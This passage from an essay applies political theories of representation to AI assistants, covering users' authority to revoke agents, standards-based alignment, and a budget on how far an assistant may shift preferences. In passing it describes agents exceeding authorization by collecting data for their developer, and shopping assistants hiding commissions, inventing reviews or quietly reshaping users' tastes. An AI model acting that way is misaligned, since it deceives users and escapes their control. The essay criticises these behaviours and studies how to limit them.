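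One of their examples is the American argument over a formula for allocating donated kidneys. Doctors and scientists dominated it at first, then had to make room for patients and donors' families. They took ten years to reach a compromise most of them could accept, and the debate both expressed and changed their ideas of what would be acceptable. Patients who disliked a draft knew whom to argue with and could come back the next year. The obvious drawback is that a company may release several new models while people are still arguing about the first. Lasting groups also favour whoever is already organized, such as the homeowners' association with its $1,200.

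### Authority without fixed wants

Users keep the right to instruct, correct or stop an AI system even when what they want changes or is uncertain. People's right to decide does not usually depend on how they came to want something. A patient can refuse an operation she agreed to yesterday, and the surgeon may not go ahead on the grounds that a television programme changed her mind. Rehfeld separated authority from the concept of representation while keeping preferences fixed, but one can instead keep authority and let preferences change.

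*Delegation Rights* (2026) defines an AI agent's authority in a way that fits the constructivist argument well, although the paper aims to settle disputes between users and online platforms. It defines the right to let an agent use one's account as a right that the user can revoke, that leaves the user as the account holder, and that gives the agent no more permissions than the user has. The definition does not refer to what the user wants. If a woman tells her agent to buy a coat and then cancels, the agent's authority does not depend on whether she has wanted the coat for ten years or saw it in an advertisement that morning.

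*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) adds a limit from the law of agency, under which an agent does wrong by exceeding what its principal authorized. For example, an agent that searches a website for its user may not also collect training data there for the company that built it. Checking compliance means comparing what the agent did with what the user allowed, which requires no theory of the user's interests.

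*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) separates authority from wants even more clearly in its instructions to AI representatives. Each representative speaks for one person in a discussion. It may change the position it argues for if somebody refutes the person's reasons, but it may not accept or reject a proposal on the person's behalf, or attribute to them a view they did not express. The person's presumed wants can therefore change during the discussion, but the decision remains theirs. The representative still has to guess how stubborn the person is, so its portrait of them includes a prediction of how they would change their mind.

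Only a narrower version of the authority assumption in Barro's and Ferejohn's models survives. In those models, the power to dismiss politicians makes them behave. A user's right to switch off an AI assistant is a weak check on one that persuades the user to like what it does. The right still protects people who notice a problem or simply want to stop using the assistant, but it doesn't guarantee good service.

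People can also keep this right but lose the habit of using it. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* warns that an AI delegate could pursue someone's stated objective while gradually reducing the person's capacity to revise it. For example, a 30-year-old man might tell a financial agent to save as much as possible. If the agent does this well for twenty years and never raises the subject again, he may not think to ask whether he would rather work less. The agent would do more to preserve his authority by asking him every few years and describing the alternatives fairly than by giving him a stop button he never thinks to use.

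### Standards for the job, and limits on influence

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose to stop treating preferences as the target of alignment. In their view, people construct preferences from their values and reasons, so preferences are evidence about those values. They accept that a system could aim at what a person would want with better information, which handles changes in preference that come from learning. But when the person's values themselves change, the new preferences may be no better informed than the old ones, and this standard then gives no basis for choosing between them.

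They would instead align each system with standards for its job. In their view, the usual training method already does something like this under a misleading name. A rater who says which answer follows the instructions better is judging how well the chatbot does its work, not what would make the rater's own life go best.

A general assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest include admitting uncertainty about what people want, letting their values change without manipulating them, and respecting other people's interests. It would also accept that some options are hard to compare. For instance, someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy, where they face a serious risk of poverty, and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom. The assistant should help this person understand the choice without pretending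 to know which option is better.

This is an advance on approval, because outsiders can often check whether an assistant met a standard. If the standard requires it to disclose a commission, it fails by not doing so, even if the user is delighted. But somebody has to set the standards, and people's ideas of good assistance may come from the assistants they already use. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake to negotiate the standards, and remark that "we had better make sure that a 'we' exists to endorse them". Disch would recognize this as the constituency paradox, since the people affected by AI may become a group only when somebody speaks for them. Where actual agreement is impossible, the proposal relies on what people would agree to, which looks like the informed preferences that Disch rejected.

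Besides its limits on inner conflict and later regret, Kanwal and Tran's *Constructive Alignment* has one on the total amount of influence. It compares a person's preferences at each time *t* with what they would have been under a chosen baseline. If Δ(*t*) is the gap between them, the system must satisfy

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(*t*) ≤ δ at every *t*,

where B is the total allowance and δ is the largest gap allowed at any one time.

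Suppose the man who likes long histories would otherwise have rated his interest in thrillers at 20 out of 100 in all ten sessions. If the assistant raises it to 30 in the first session and it stays there, the gap is 10 in every session and uses 100 of the allowance. The same change in the last session uses only 10. The rule is therefore strictest about early, lasting changes, which seems sensible. Kanwal and Tran describe the second condition as a limit on the speed of change, but as written it limits the size of the gap, so the assistant could create a gap of δ in one session.

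How much influence is permitted depends on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest using a minimal level of intervention in some cases and a human tutor in education. A tutor may inspire a lifelong love of chemistry, so that baseline permits a good deal of influence. Kanwal and Tran also recognize that comparing people with what they would have been if left alone can preserve the effects of addiction or discrimination.

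Two further rules help. The system must not act in ways expected to increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape people's preferences, and it should keep people's future options open when it is unsure what they want. The first rule would have excluded many of the chatbots' inaccurate claims in the experiments on political opinion. Kanwal and Tran add that requirements should become stricter as a system's influence grows, so a program that sorts holiday photographs would not need to meet all of them.

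### Does constructivism excuse manipulation?

A company could use constructivism to excuse a chatbot that shapes what people want, arguing that this is nothing unusual because other people shape everyone's wants anyway.

The excuse fails because, although all wants have causes, not all causes are equally acceptable. All beliefs have causes too, and we still distinguish a careful experiment from a bribed witness. As with the staged search for weapons in Iraq, we can often recognize manipulation by what the manipulator did, such as a shopping assistant hiding a commission or inventing reviews. Fossen's test also requires the assistant to act for the customer, which it doesn't do if the commission determines its advice.

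In practice, the priority assumption is more useful to a manipulator, who can cite satisfied customers as proof of having given people what they wanted. Constructivism removes that defence. It is less helpful with an assistant that is honest, sincere and always available, and that slowly shifts millions of people towards its own tastes. Disch would ask whether those people still hear other views and can object, but she gives no figure for how much influence is too much.

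### Earlier wants, wellbeing and autonomy

Another objection is that we can still judge a system by something it did not create, such as what people wanted before they used it, how well their lives are going, or how much they think for themselves.

Earlier wants are useful when someone has given a clear instruction, as when the man tells the assistant not to turn him into a thriller reader. They become less useful the longer people use such systems. A girl who starts talking to an assistant at six will have hardly any adult wants that predate it, and when a man has just changed assistants, the previous assistant may have produced his "earlier wants".

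Wellbeing provides a minimum standard. An assistant that leaves its users sleepless, lonely and in debt is serving them badly, however much they praise it. But measures of sleep and debt do not show whether someone should read histories or thrillers, or give up a secure job to write poetry.

Autonomy is the most promising of the three. Sharma and colleagues regard people as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically theirs, or their actions do not fit their values. Under this definition, people can change or come to rely on something without being disempowered, as when someone with a satellite receiver forgets how to navigate by the stars. Many people also care about deciding for themselves. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18 percent of respondents opposed AI that argues for a position and tries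 to influence users, some because they wanted to "make their own decision" and others because they feared bias.

The difficulty is in the word "authentically". Sharma and colleagues describe someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might lead this person to put economic needs above the forest without stating anything false. To call the resulting judgment inauthentic, we need to know something about the values the person had apart from the assistant, but those values may have come from a parent, a teacher or a political party.

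The best constructivist reply is to accept all three standards as partial and to deny only that any of them is free of influence. Testing a particular assistant requires only a standard that this assistant did not supply, even if someone else shaped it. The person's love of forests may have come from a scout leader, but it can still count against an assistant that weakened it. This requirement is much weaker than the priority assumption and can often be met, though less often if people get their news, advice and company from the same system.

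### Rivals, publicity and elections

The comparison with politicians may be too favorable to AI. A politician who portrays a district badly has opponents who want to point this out. Speeches are mostly public, so journalists can compare what the politician told the shipyard with what the politician told taxpayers, and voters can eventually vote the politician out for the whole district.

A chatbot talks to people one at a time, usually in private and with no opponent present. If it describes a user's marriage unfairly, the spouse isn't there to give their side. It may have similar conversations with millions of people without any of them knowing about the others. Nobody elected the chatbot, and a user who stops using it doesn't remove it for anyone else.

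Some of the differences between politicians and chatbots favour AI. Broockman and Butler had to persuade eight legislators to randomize their letters, whereas a developer can randomly assign different versions of a chatbot to users and record every word. It can also instruct the chatbot to present the other side, which few politicians would agree to do. But the developer usually decides whether anyone runs these tests and who sees the results.

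The objection is factually correct, and it defeats any argument that AI may shape people's wants simply because politicians do. It leaves constructivism intact, because the constructivists' own standards lead to the same conclusion. Saward gives weight to acceptance only where people hear competing claims and can refuse them, and Disch asks whether the system as a whole stays open to challenge. A private conversation with a single chatbot falls short of both standards, so a user's acceptance should count for less than a voter's until something makes up for the lack of competing claims and publicity.

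*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) treats legitimacy as an audience's judgment that someone is using power rightfully. It lists credible representation, reasons that ordinary people can follow, and review "with teeth" as conditions for its proposals to work. Review is especially important because a persuasive system could win recognition as easily as approval. Reviewers would need access to evidence of how a chatbot changes people, and the power to make the developer act on it.

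Competition between developers could supply some of the missing rivals, since a user can ask a second company's assistant whether the first one's advice was fair. This works only if the two assistants differ. If both companies train on similar ratings, their assistants may describe the user the same way, just as both parties in the town of 100 voters might call it a town of homeowners. Researchers could check for this by giving several companies' assistants the same conversations and comparing their accounts of what the user wants.
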